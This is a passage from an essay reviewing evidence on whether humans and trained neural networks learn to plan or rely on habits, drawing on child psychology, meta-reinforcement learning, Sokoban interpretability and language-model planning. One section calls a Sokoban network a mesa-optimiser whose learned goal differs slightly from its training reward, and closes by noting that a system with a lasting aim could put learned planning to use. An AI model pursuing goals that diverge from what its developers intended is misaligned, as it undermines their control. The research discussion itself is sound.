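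Carlsmith places people between brittle rule-followers and flexible goal-pursuers. He calls the brittle end "sphex-ish", after a digger wasp known for repeating its routine whenever an experimenter disturbs it. Varied environments favour explicit reasoning, while the need to act quickly in a narrow range of environments favours heuristics. He expects even very advanced AI systems to keep some heuristics, because their computing power and experience will be limited.

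Carlsmith illustrates this messiness with two applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to donate his wages to animal charities, while Fred is indifferent to animals and enjoys the work. They are equally strong and clever, but Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion will distract him and make him too gentle. An AI that performed its tasks only as a means to a hidden goal might have a similar handicap. But Carlsmith points out that spies work effectively for governments they despise, so the handicap need not be large.

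If AI systems are messy in this way, one small adjustment in training may not be enough to give them a new goal. Carlsmith also suspects that people who think about AI risk may rely too much on the example of utility maximisers. He still thinks a messy agent can seek power, as people do.

### A snacker who builds a company

A woman might eat crisps whenever she walks through her kitchen, hungry or not, and also spend ten years building a company that makes hearing aids. Nobody in this dispute would be surprised by her, but they would disagree about which facts about her matter.

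The crisps are weak evidence that learned minds remain heuristic. Anyone who makes that claim also has to show that heuristics built the company. She may have built it that way, hiring people as her last employer did, answering whichever email came next and raising money because other founders were. Investors, staff and contracts may have kept the company on course when she lost interest. Luck could also have made her look like a planner. If thousands of people start companies by following different rules of thumb, a few of the companies will do well, and their founders will seem to have planned their success.

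It would help to know what she did when her routines failed. If a regulator banned the main component in year four, and she redesigned the product, found a new supplier and persuaded her investors to wait, all without similar experience to draw on, a list of triggered responses would explain her actions poorly. Soares would need no further evidence, since she kept returning to the same target. Millidge would also want to know whether she found the solution by generalising from experience or by searching. A strange enough crisis should defeat her if she generalised, whereas more time to think should have helped her if she searched, even in a crisis unlike any she had known.

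A large-scale version of outcome devaluation would show what she was pursuing. Suppose she learns in year eight that a cheap cure will soon make hearing aids unnecessary. If she wanted people to hear, she might support the cure. If she wanted money, she should sell the company quickly. If she keeps expanding the factory, running the company may have become a habit, or, as with the people who kept working for snacks, she may have a goal the observer overlooked, such as protecting her employees' jobs. Her own explanation would be useful but not conclusive. Pope warned on AXRP that introspection reveals the products of learning, not the process, and that people should not take its results literally.

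The relevant fact for Turner's argument is instead whether she would take a pill that gave her the satisfaction of success without the company. Her refusal would suggest that she wants something other than reward. It would not suggest that she acts only on reflex, since she would have to foresee what the pill would do.

Her restraint is what matters most for AI risk. She goes home for dinner, obeys most laws and would not poison a competitor. People who expect learned minds to be fairly harmless can point to this restraint, but they need to know its source. If it comes from many learned values that keep one another in check, a trained network could have something similar. It might instead come from social instincts that evolution built in, which a network could lack, or from courts and rivals too powerful for her to ignore, which a network could become powerful enough to disregard.

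People who expect learned minds to become planners also need to know where a person's foresight comes from. Her good decisions do not show whether she was born with most of that ability, worked it out herself or learned it from other people.

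## Whether human planning is built in, learned or taught, 2008 to 2026

The hearing-aid founder's foresight is much weaker evidence about trained networks if she was born with it than if she learned it from experience. If she learned it from other people, it matters whether a network could do the same, and language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

These explanations can combine. A child might be born able to look one step ahead, improve with practice, and learn from a parent how to save up for a bicycle. The age at which an ability appears doesn't show whether it is built in, learned or taught, since even traits that aren't learned, such as adult teeth, can appear years after birth.

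### Planning in children

In 2008 Klossek, Russell and Dickinson adapted the rat devaluation test for young children. Two touchscreen actions each played clips from a different cartoon. The researchers then showed one of the cartoons repeatedly until it lost its appeal, and let the children choose between the actions with the videos switched off. Children aged two to four favoured the action that had played the fresher cartoon. Like the rats, they had to combine what they knew about each action with what they had since learned about the cartoons. Toddlers from 18 months also preferred the fresher cartoon when their actions still played the clips, but that needs no foresight, because a child can react to each clip as it appears.

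A two-year-old probably wasn't taught to do this, but has had plenty of time to learn it from experience. According to *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development*, infants seem able to predict the effects of their actions after about nine months. *Mechanistic Foundations of Goal-Directed Control* (2026) describes recent accounts in which infants pursue goals from the outset. If those accounts are right, some goal pursuit is probably built in, although acting to get an effect is very different from comparing alternatives.

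How children learn an action also affects how they do on the test. In a later experiment, 42 three- and four-year-olds in Cambridge learned two such actions. Half always had both options on the screen, and the other half saw one at a time. The children who had seen both options together then favoured the fresher cartoon, while the others performed both actions about equally. Each child saw only about ten clips per action, which can hardly create a strong habit, so a child who fails the test may still be able to plan. Rats show a similar difference between training with one lever and training with two.

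Planning seems to emerge much later on the two-step task. *From Creatures of Habit to Goal-Directed Learners* (Decker, Otto and colleagues, 2016) compared children, adolescents and adults. Stored values influenced choices at every age, but the researchers found no sign of planning in the children, some in the adolescents and more in the adults.

It would be odd if two-year-olds could plan but schoolchildren could not. The two-step task is harder than the tasks given to two-year-olds, and planning in it earns almost no extra reward. In *Computational and behavioral markers of model-based decision making in childhood*, Smid, Kool and colleagues (2023) therefore tested 85 children aged 5 to 11 on a version of the spaceship game, in which planning earns more reward. Even the youngest showed several signs of planning, and older children planned more. Schoolchildren's earlier failure to show planning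 in the two-step task was probably due at least partly to the task.

In *Neurocognitive basis of model-based decision making and its metacontrol in childhood*, Smid, Ganesan and colleagues (2023) gave the game to 69 children aged 6 to 13 and 24 adults. The adults planned more when more was at stake, but the children did not reliably do so, even though 96% of them could correctly report after practising which ships went to which planet. Children who matched their planning to the stakes better also tended to do better on a test of inhibition, the ability to hold back an automatic response. Children therefore seem to be able to plan before they are good at deciding when to. Experience could teach them when planning is worthwhile, as Kool and colleagues suggested for adults, but the front of the brain is also still maturing at these ages, which may contribute.

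People can become better planners and more habitual at the same time as they grow up. In *Maturation of striatal dopamine supports the development of habitual behavior through adolescence*, researchers measured planning, model-free learning and plain repetition of the previous first choice in a two-step task, and all three increased with age. Finding many habits in a capable mind is therefore poor evidence that its planning has stopped improving. In *Compulsivity is linked to reduced adolescent development of goal-directed control*, researchers tested 569 people aged 14 to 24 twice, about 18 months apart, and found that goal-directed control developed less in more compulsive people.

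A richer game lets researchers measure judgement and search separately. In *Distinct Developmental Trajectories In The Cognitive Components Of Complex Planning*, Ma, Phaneuf and colleagues had 156 people aged 8 to 25 play 35 games of four-in-a-row against computer opponents. They used van Opheusden's model of the game to estimate how well each person judged positions and how many moves ahead they searched. Judgement improved most between childhood and early adolescence, while depth of search kept growing into adulthood. Among players aged 8 to 12, those with better judgement played better, and deeper search made no detectable difference. Among players aged 18 to 25, those who searched deeper played better, and better judgement made no detectable difference.

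This is what we would expect if people first build heuristics and later use them to guide a search. But the players differed in age, schooling and experience of other games, so we can't tell from the study which of these deepened the search. Harhen (2026) reports in *Structure inference in complex environments improves from childhood to adulthood* that people also get better at working out how their surroundings behave as they grow up. Some of what looks like better planning may therefore come from a better model of their surroundings.

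### A network that learned to learn

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, proposed how a brain could acquire model-based behaviour through model-free training. In their theory, dopamine slowly adjusts the connections of the prefrontal cortex and the deeper areas it works with. These areas form a recurrent network, whose activity at one moment feeds into its activity at the next, so it can hold information about recent actions and rewards. After the network has trained on many related tasks, its changing activity acts as a second learning procedure. Like Branwen's network with a memory, it can then adapt within a few trials without further training.

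They showed this with an artificial network of 48 memory units. At each step the network received its current observation, its last action and its last reward. A model-free method trained it on a two-step task in which each option led to its usual second-stage state 80% of the time. One of those states paid off 90% of the time and the other 10%, with a 2.5% chance on each trial that these probabilities would swap. After 10,000 episodes of 100 trials, the researchers froze every connection and tested the network on 300 more episodes.

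The frozen network behaved like a planner: it tended to switch options after a rare transition led to a reward. A planning algorithm's prediction errors accounted for 89% of the variation in the network's prediction errors. The part of the model-free errors unrelated to planning accounted for almost none. Rats that learned a similar version of the task also chose like planners. People usually show a mixture of planning and model-free choice, which this simulation did not reproduce.

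The network could have done this without searching through possible futures. Suppose option A usually leads to state Y, and B usually leads to X. Because these connections never changed, the network could use two fixed responses, choosing A when Y was more likely to be rewarded and B when X was. It would only have to keep track of which state was better. If both states start out equally likely to be the better one, a reward in Y makes the odds 9 to 1 in favor of Y, since the chances of reward are 0.9 in the better state and 0.1 in the other. Ignoring the small chance of a swap, a second reward in Y raises the odds to 81 to 1. One failure in Y then lowers them to 9 to 1, so the network should stay with A.

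A policy based only on the last trial would have switched after that failure. Wang and colleagues' analysis showed that the network's choices reflected several earlier trials, which is evidence against such a policy but does not rule out a running tally with two fixed responses. Swapping the transitions after training would be a better test. A network with only those responses would keep choosing the wrong option, whereas a planner that updated its model would adjust once it had observed where each option now led.

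In a comment on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah called the result "extremely basic RL theory". He argued that an agent that doesn't know which option gives reward has to look at what has happened so far, so successful training will naturally produce a policy that depends on that history.

Byrnes made a related criticism. Someone may learn that flashcards help them study, which we could call learning to learn, and also that flattering vain, powerful people is useful. Byrnes suspects that the same part of the brain learns both lessons in the same way, and would describe them simply as good abstract actions, or habits, that experience has reinforced. Millidge replied that he saw little difference between the two descriptions. He thought the abstract habits people learn include how to plan.

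The critics are right that the simulation does not reveal a new kind of learning. But if reward can teach a habit of planning, calling it a habit does not make the plans less effective. The important limitation is that the network mastered only one small family of tasks, and nothing in the result suggests that it could handle a very different one, such as planning a journey.

Wang and colleagues also suggested a test in animals. If dopamine teaches the prefrontal cortex to behave in a model-based way, disrupting dopamine signals early in training should stop this behaviour from emerging. That result would be much stronger evidence about brains than the simulation, which shows only that such a mechanism can work.

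### Plans learned from other people

An essay drafted in 2023 and published in 2026 argues almost the opposite, that people do not acquire a general planning procedure at all, whether from genes or from reward. In this view, apparent long-range planning is a collection of separate behaviours that people learn from one another. A student near the end of school looks at universities because that is normal, or because the sort of person they want to be would do it. A founder in Silicon Valley takes on an admired role that includes working hard, asking for help and talking about goals.

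The writer argues that these behaviours achieve things because culture has selected them. People who acted effectively gained status, others copied them, and over thousands of years the surviving customs came to look goal-directed. An animal as clever as a human, but with weaker social rewards, would get very good at moving around and meeting its immediate needs but would never develop long-range planning.

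The essay rests largely on introspection, and its writer admits to knowing little about the relevant fields, but it raises a real difficulty. When Byrnes orders a cake, it may arrive a week later, after he has done thousands of other things, so it is unclear how his brain could pick out the decision to order it and strengthen that one. The writer thinks it doesn't, and that Byrnes had learned from other people that one can order food well in advance.

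Rats show that some planning needs no culture. In Adams and Dickinson's experiment, rats pressed a lever less for a pellet after it had made them ill, and they had no one to copy. But they may have needed direct experience of the pellet's new effect. Balleine and Dickinson found that rats adjusted only if they had tasted the food again after the illness, although Rescorla later questioned whether this was always necessary. People can adjust without such experience, for example by no longer buying a food after hearing that it has been recalled.

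The writer's claim is about long-range planning, so rats that look a few seconds ahead do not refute it. They do show that an animal without human culture can use what it knows about an action's outcome. This makes the delay before the cake arrives less of a problem, because a planner does not have to wait for a reward to strengthen the whole sequence. It can combine the facts that the bakery takes orders, delivery takes a week, and the party is next Saturday. People learn many such facts from others, but someone who reads a railway timetable can work out a journey that nobody has taught them and that perhaps nobody has ever made.

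Planning over seconds and planning over years may be different skills. Ma and colleagues asked their players how much they thought about the future in daily life. Older players reported thinking about it more, but once the researchers controlled for age, the answers had no detectable relation to how deeply players searched in the game. Questionnaires are crude, so this is modest evidence, but it is a reason not to treat a good score in a two-second game as a sign that someone can organise ten years of work.

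The social account is most plausible for careers, savings and other things that a culture has established ways of doing. It is weakest when people face a long problem that no custom covers, such as the founder's banned component. Even there, other people's knowledge of suppliers, regulators and contracts would have helped her a good deal. Much of human foresight could therefore be individual planning that draws on other people's knowledge. To find out how much, an experiment would have to give people an unfamiliar problem lasting months.

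If the writer is right, reward alone is unlikely to turn a network's reflexes into a general ability to plan, because it did not in people. But a network that imitates people could acquire the customs that let them pursue distant goals.

### Evolution and a single lifetime

Pope thinks training an AI is much more like a person's lifetime of learning than like evolution. AI training and human learning both adjust a system's connections through experience, whereas evolution changed the genes that set up the brain's learning process and rewards. When considering how an AI's values will relate to its training, he gives about 66% of the weight to evidence from human learning and 4% to evidence from human evolution. He points out that billions of people have each formed values, while our species evolved only once.

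One critic objected that those billions of people share much the same reward circuits and brain structure, which AI developers would have to find for themselves through a process more like evolution. Pope replied that people born blind still develop human values, although they lack all visual rewards and use their visual cortex for other things. Learning must therefore tolerate considerable changes to the brain. The reply is fair for values, but it does not show that people would still learn to plan without whatever innate machinery planning uses.

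Even a brain that learns nearly everything could have a built-in planner. In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), Byrnes estimates that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are useless early in life and become helpful only through experience. But he thinks the learning algorithms and overall architecture of this part are innate. AlphaGo likewise combines built-in and learned parts, since engineers wrote its search and training only helped to guide it. In the same way, people could learn everything they know about cakes and companies but inherit the procedure that combines this knowledge.

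Wang and colleagues' simulation has no inherited planning procedure, but its slow training is hard to match with what one person experiences in a lifetime. The network practiced the two-step task for a million trials, while each participant in the original human experiment had 201. In another simulation, the researchers copied a task in which monkeys choose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hides food. After a few hundred pairs of objects, the monkeys needed only one trial with a new pair to learn which object to choose. Of 50 networks, 14 eventually learned to do this with new pictures, after about 100,000 six-trial problems on each of 32 parallel copies.

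The networks also had to learn to see and to keep looking at the screen, whereas the monkeys started with a monkey's brain and years of experience, so the comparison with a lifetime is uncertain. Training that starts from random connections has to produce some of what evolution gives an animal, as well as what the animal learns. It might succeed, because it can use far more data than any animal gets, but we can't infer from an adult's ability to plan how much data it would take.

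### How trained networks differ from brains

Innate drives that reward much more than survival help people learn. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives as examples play, exploration and the tendency to attend to faces and voices. Young songbirds remember an adult's song, and their dopamine neurons respond when their own singing comes closer to it. Drives like these lead an animal to the experiences it needs, including chances to learn from others. Planning might be harder for a network to learn without them.

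The brain's structure may also make planning easier to learn. Wang and colleagues' proposal requires a network that can keep information about recent actions and rewards, and they think certain loops through the prefrontal cortex are especially suited to this. Most language models lack such loops, but they can process their earlier words as input, which gives them another way to adapt without changing their connections.

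Brains also keep learning for life. The Asterisk essay notes that developers normally fix a language model's knowledge when training ends. A person can turn a plan into a habit by repeating it, but a model with fixed connections cannot do so in the same way. It can save notes about what worked, and developers can later train it on its own successful attempts. Neither is quite the gradual, automatic change that made the overtrained rats keep pressing.

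Limited working memory gives people, but perhaps not networks, a reason to rely on heuristics. Adults who are new to the two-step task can almost stop planning when they have to do a demanding second task as well, whereas a language model can write down thousands of intermediate steps. If human planning is shallow because memory is limited, people may be a poor guide to how much such a model will plan. However, Smid and colleagues found no link between children's planning and their scores on memory and reasoning tests, so memory may not be the main limit at every age.

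Language models also learn from text in which people have written down their plans, such as recipes, business proposals and military histories. A child mostly sees what other people do and has to guess their reasons, but writers often state the goal, the alternatives and the reason for each step. This could make planning much easier for a model to learn than it was for people. It also makes a model's good plans harder to interpret, because each may be a new combination of steps, a lightly altered copy, or the product of a search the model learned by imitating people who were searching. Networks that learn a game or a maze without human examples do not have this problem.

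## Planning in neural networks trained without a planner, 2017 to 2026

Engineers often build a planner into a learning system rather than rely on training to produce one. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), for example, gave AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, the rules of each game and a tree search (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). A neural network learned everything else by playing against itself, starting from random moves.

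For each position, the network gives every move a probability, p, and estimates the result of the game, v. The search uses p to choose which moves to explore and v to judge the positions it reaches. It then produces its own move probabilities, π, based on how often it tried each move. Once the game has ended with result z (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss), training adjusts the network to reduce

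(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty for large connection strengths. The first term improves the network's forecasts, and the second pulls its move probabilities towards those of the search. Suppose the network gives one move 60% and another 40%, but the search finds a strong reply to the first move and gives it only 20%. Training then shifts the network towards 20% and 80%, so the next search starts from a better guess.

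This guidance let the search be very selective. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a champion chess program, examined 70 million, and AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) describes a similar method for the board game Hex and compares the search to deliberate human thought and the network to intuition.

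Researchers at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) and Microsoft Research Asia built a hybrid system closer to the psychology of habitual and goal-directed control. According to OIST's *Simplicity versus adaptability*, the system's habits narrow the options that its planner considers. In a simulated maze, it shifted from planning to habit with practice, because its habitual behaviour became less random and the system favours whichever behaviour is more certain.

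Systems like AlphaZero are good evidence that learned responses and planning work well together. Their designers built in the planning, though, so they are not evidence that training produces it. AlphaZero was already searching in its first game of chess, when its network was still untrained.

### A puzzle-solver with no planner

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network to play Sokoban with a model-free method related to REINFORCE. They gave it no simulator of the game and no search procedure. The network's memory had the same grid layout as the board, and its best version had three layers that ran three times before each move.

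After a billion steps of practice, the network solved 99% of test levels. Three other networks, each with a built-in structure meant for planning, solved between 56% and 84%. The network had trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data and do better with more time to compute. To test whether extra time helped, they made the trained network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve.

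This suggests planning, but a large enough collection of heuristics might also handle new levels and need a few steps to settle on a response. Researchers had to look inside the network to find out which explanation was right.

### Finding the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network of the same design. They guessed that if the network planned, it would represent, for each square of the board, the direction (if any) in which it would next push a box off the square and the direction (if any) from which it would next step onto the square.

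They looked for these facts with probes, simple formulas for predicting a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. Each probe used only the activity at one square and had 160 adjustable numbers, so it had little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. The probes predicted the network's future moves far better than similar probes that were given the board instead of the network's activity. The predicted moves usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets, though often with a mistake or a missing step.

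A network could contain such predictions without using them, so Bush and colleagues next examined how the predictions developed. They made the network wait for five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds of internal computation. The predictions became more accurate over these rounds, on average across 1,000 levels. In individual levels, several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes the network replaced an obvious route with a longer one because the obvious route was blocked. These examples show that the network can revise a plan, but they do not establish how often it does.

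Finally, the researchers tried to change the network's plan. They designed two types of level, each with a short route and a long one. In one type the network chose where to walk, and in the other it chose where to push a box. They made 200 versions of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. The network normally took the short route. The researchers added the activity pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar strength.

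| Layer changed | Walking route, plan patterns | Walking route, random patterns | Box route, plan patterns | Box route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely among the random patterns, but the plan patterns clearly did better. So the network's later behaviour depends on the plan that the probes read. The plan also seems to explain why extra thinking time helps. In snapshots from the first 50 million steps of training, Bush and colleagues found that extra time helped more in those where the probes could read the plan more accurately.

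Erik Jenner and colleagues had earlier found signs of look-ahead in a chess network, but that network had learned from games played with a search and may have partly copied the search. The Sokoban network had no search to copy, but its task and design were still favourable for learning to plan, because the whole board was visible, the rules never changed and the memory matched the board square by square. Bush and colleagues say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

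### How the network builds a route

A system can have a plan without having searched for it. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and a search as a process that generates several whole or partial plans, evaluates their outcomes and selects the best. The paper's Sokoban network had plans, since a probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

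They found much less evidence of search. They could not find a value attached to each candidate plan, and the benefit of thinking time was unrelated to how many positions a standard search program had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not perform search as they defined it.

They also noticed that the network sometimes walked in circles before making a push it could not undo. Its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. Each step slightly reduced its reward, so training had apparently favored circling because the benefit of more time to plan outweighed the loss.

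In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out much of the mechanism. Parts of the network's memory act as maps, one for each direction. High activity at a square on the "right" map means the network will push a box right from that square. Connections between the maps extend each route a square or so at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. These connections encode where a push would take a box, so they amount to part of a model of the game, although the training method was model-free.

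Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. If a growing route hits a wall, the negative activity spreads back along the route and erases it, so that another route can take its place. If two routes from the same box remain, the one with the stronger activity suppresses the other.

To test this account, the researchers erased what 59 of these maps had carried over from earlier moves. The network's success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to 37 other parts of its memory. They found similar mechanisms in four more networks they trained from different random starting points.

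Whether this counts as search depends on how strictly the term is defined. Routes compete and dead ends disappear, but the network does not seem to calculate how much reward each route would bring. It does work out a route for each new level, so memorised responses to familiar boards would explain the results poorly. This is closer to direct than to amortised optimisation, although the network had to learn the procedure during training.

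### When thinking pays

The Sokoban network thinks whenever it runs, whereas a language model that reasons in words has to output those words as actions. The words bring no reward themselves and change nothing in the outside world. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) asked why training on reward would encourage such actions. They concluded that an internal action can increase reward when it triggers a useful ability that the policy already has.

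Their simplest example is a corridor of ten cells with a reward at the right-hand end. The agent has two internal settings, and its initial policy always moves left in setting 0 and right in setting 1. Changing the setting takes one step, and each step of delay multiplies the reward's value by 0.9.

Suppose the agent is in setting 0, five moves from the reward. Training compares the possible next steps, assuming the agent will follow its old policy afterwards. A move to the right is worth nothing, because the old policy would then take the agent left again. If the agent changes to setting 1, it will reach the reward after six steps, counting the change itself, which is worth 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. So the agent learns to change the setting before it moves.

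The advantage of changing the setting is temporary. The agent soon learns to move right in setting 0 when it is next to the reward. This raises the value of moving right from the cell before, and the improvement spreads back along the corridor. From five moves away, going straight to the reward is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, compared with 0.53 for changing the setting first. After four rounds of training, the agent still changes its setting when it is far from the reward but not when it is close, and after ten rounds it no longer changes it at all.

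Hanna and Corrado prove that a perfect policy in their model would never think, because it could immediately take the action that thinking would have led to. Thinking helps only while the policy is imperfect. Similarly, practice reduces planning in simple tasks, though thinking may always remain useful for a system that keeps meeting new problems.

They also tested the idea in a grid of 25 squares. They first trained an agent to wander between two opposite corners, with the letter A or B in its record showing which corner it was heading for. They then rewarded it for visiting both corners in a particular order, which it had not practised. An agent that could produce the letters itself learned this much faster than one that could not. Once trained, it produced an A, walked to one corner, produced a B and walked to the other. Agents without the earlier training learned nothing, even if they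 could produce letters.

The letters triggered skills, and nothing suggests that the agent compared routes. Model-free training can therefore produce useful thinking that is not planning. Whether thinking in words amounts to planning depends on which abilities the words trigger. A language model trained on human text may have learned abilities that involve comparing alternatives.

Hanna and Corrado tested whether such models benefit from intermediate steps by asking 11 of them to add five four-digit numbers. When the models had to answer at once, none was right more than 7.2% of the time. When the researchers supplied the correct partial sums, accuracy ranged from 28.5% to 96.1%. This shows that the models could use good intermediate steps, but not that they would have produced them on their own.

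### Good routes without a search

Reward can also improve performance on a planning task without producing a planner. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analysed a small language model that had to find routes through a network of 100 points. When the model is given only example routes to copy, it learns how often each next step occurs. If 8 of 10 examples that pass through one point on the way to a target go next to point Q, the model will choose Q 80% of the time. It does not combine links from different examples to find other routes.

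The researchers then consider training that gives a reward of 1 for a correct route and 0 for any other. They prove that a basic model-free method with this reward works like imitation, except that the model imitates its own successes. It improves because it tries new routes and some of them work. Its choices also become less varied, even after it gets every training problem right. In this analysis, the next step depends only on the current point and the target, so training produces a better table of responses but no search.

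Whether a trained policy plans therefore depends on the task and the network's design as well as the training method. Similar methods produced a planner for Sokoban, a way of triggering old skills in the grid and something close to a table of responses here. Sokoban has too many possible boards to memorise, mistakes have severe consequences, and the network could repeat its calculations before each move.

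This rules out one simple version of the argument from habits, in which model-free learning can produce only heuristics. It also makes it more plausible that people learn to plan partly through reward, as Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues proposed, although the Sokoban network needed a billion steps of practice.

### Planning and improvising in language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but it may prepare for later ones. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) set two conditions for calling this planning. The model's activity must contain a feature that promotes a particular later token. Suppressing that feature early on must also change the next token and at least one token in between, and stop the later token from appearing. If the feature matters only immediately before its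 token appears, the model is improvising.

One of their tests was a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". They describe earlier work in which Lindsey and colleagues found that features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku before it began the second line. The model normally ended that line with "rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it wrote a different line ending in "habit".

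Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, completed the same couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Nainani and colleagues found no feature that met both conditions. The features for "habit" affected the output only when the model reached the last word. Both models produced a suitable rhyme, so a reader could not tell from the poems which model had planned.

Gemma did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort pairs by their second item, which is numbered 1 in the programming language. The model was already preparing the "1" when it wrote a comma several tokens earlier. When the researchers suppressed the feature for "1", the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed. Among 60 tasks the model could solve, they found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not clearly classify the other 36. They found no rule that predicted which method it would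 use.

The model had been further trained to follow instructions. An earlier version without this training solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It often planned for these too, but badly. In one case it was preparing for two different formulas, and it answered correctly once the researchers suppressed the wrong one. The comparison favours the later version, because the researchers had selected tasks that it could solve. Still, the results suggest that training to predict text had already produced some planning, and that later training improved the plans.

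These plans are modest because preparing one later token takes less planning than comparing the consequences of several actions. The two models date from 2024. Some cases are impossible to interpret because suppressing features can make a model produce nonsense.

A language model's first plan may also poorly predict what it ends up doing. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) suggest that a model is less certain how to continue text written by people than text it has written itself, so it relies at first on general expectations and follows the request more closely as it writes more.

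In one experiment, two small models were shown 64 numbers drawn at random around a set average and asked for more. When the average was 10, the first new number from Llama-3.1-8B averaged −1.9, and later numbers moved towards the correct average. When Llama was given 64 numbers it had produced itself, its first new number averaged 9.4. The other model, Qwen-2.5-7B, started much closer to the correct average, and the source of the numbers made no reliable difference.

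In another experiment, the models guessed the heights of 60 people, one after another. As the list grew, the researchers could predict later guesses more accurately from the models' internal activity. They interpret this as the models' plans becoming firmer. But the models always chose their most likely next token, which can make lists repetitive, and a repetitive list is easy to predict even without a plan. The evidence that the lists start out biased is stronger than the evidence that planning explains the bias.

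### Learning when to plan

People plan more when planning is more worthwhile, and designers can train a machine to do something similar. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) gave a system a fast reactive policy and a slower planner, then used model-free training to teach it which to use. The system had information about how uncertain the reactive policy was, how far away the goal was and its own recent choices. Computing a ten-move plan took as long as making five moves.

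The reactive policy was trained on only half of the tasks. In a simplified version of Sokoban, the combined system took 24.3 units of time on average to reach the goal, compared with 44.7 for the best fixed strategy and 133 for always reacting. It also did better than every fixed strategy in the other four environments. When planning became slower, the system planned less often, but the mix of short and long plans hardly changed.

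The researchers then let the reactive policy learn from the planner's actions in three of the environments. As the policy improved, the system used it more and eventually stopped planning. Overtrained rats show a similar shift, and the system considers both uncertainty and lost time, as theories of arbitration in the brain do. The system learned to arbitrate between the two methods, but Labiosa and Hanna supplied the planner, an accurate model of each environment and the signals for choosing between the methods.

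### A plan is not a lasting goal

The Sokoban network keeps returning to a target. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced a poor plan on it in their 2024 study and then stopped interfering, it usually formed a better plan and followed that. Soares calls this kind of persistence wanting, though here it is limited to one puzzle.

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues went further and called the network a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that has learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. They also found that its goal differs slightly from what training rewarded. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each step, but the activity that represents a route does not weaken as the route gets longer. The network tends to take short routes because the activity representing them joins up first. The researchers exploited this to make it choose the longer of two routes. The difference is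 harmless here, and it supports Turner's point that reward can shape a policy without becoming its goal.

However, although the network plans a new route for every level, its choice of goal is more like a habit, because training has fixed it. If its designers stopped training it and then decided that boxes on targets were worthless, it would keep finding routes for the boxes, because it has no way to receive that information. It would fail an outcome devaluation test while planning nearly every push, so psychologists would not call its behaviour goal-directed.

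A person such as the hearing-aid founder can have the opposite combination, with a goal that lasts for years and very little planning on most days. None of the network experiments described here tested for such a lasting goal. The Sokoban levels ended after at most 120 steps, and Claude's plan to rhyme with "grab it" lasted one line. The request for a couplet supplied the goal, and the next request could supply a different one.

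The difference matters for arguments about AI risk. A system can plan well for whatever task it receives without having any aim that outlasts the task. But if it did acquire a lasting aim, it could pursue that aim using the planning ability it had learned for other purposes.

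## Tests of habit and goal pursuit given to language models, 2024 to 2026

Most psychological tests of habit and planning need only a record of choices, so researchers can give them to a language model without looking inside it. In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) gave 35 models text versions of seven experiments, including the two-step task. The results are now out of date, since the best-known models they tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, are from 2023, but later studies have used similar text versions of the two-step task.

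The model read that it would travel to foreign planets in search of treasure. It chose a spaceship to planet X or planet Y, then chose one of two aliens to trade with. The ship reached the chosen planet 70% of the time. Before every choice, the model saw a list of its earlier trips, up to 20 in all. The model's weights never changed, so it could learn only from this list.

Suppose the list shows four trips on the ship to Y. Two reached Y, and one of them brought treasure. The other two went off course to X, and both brought treasure. A planner should take the ship to X next. A model-free learner has stored only that the ship to Y brought treasure on three of four trips, so it should take that ship again.

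Coda-Forno and colleagues scored planning by fitting the formula

tendency to repeat = b₀ + b₁ × reward + b₂ × common + b₃ × reward × common,

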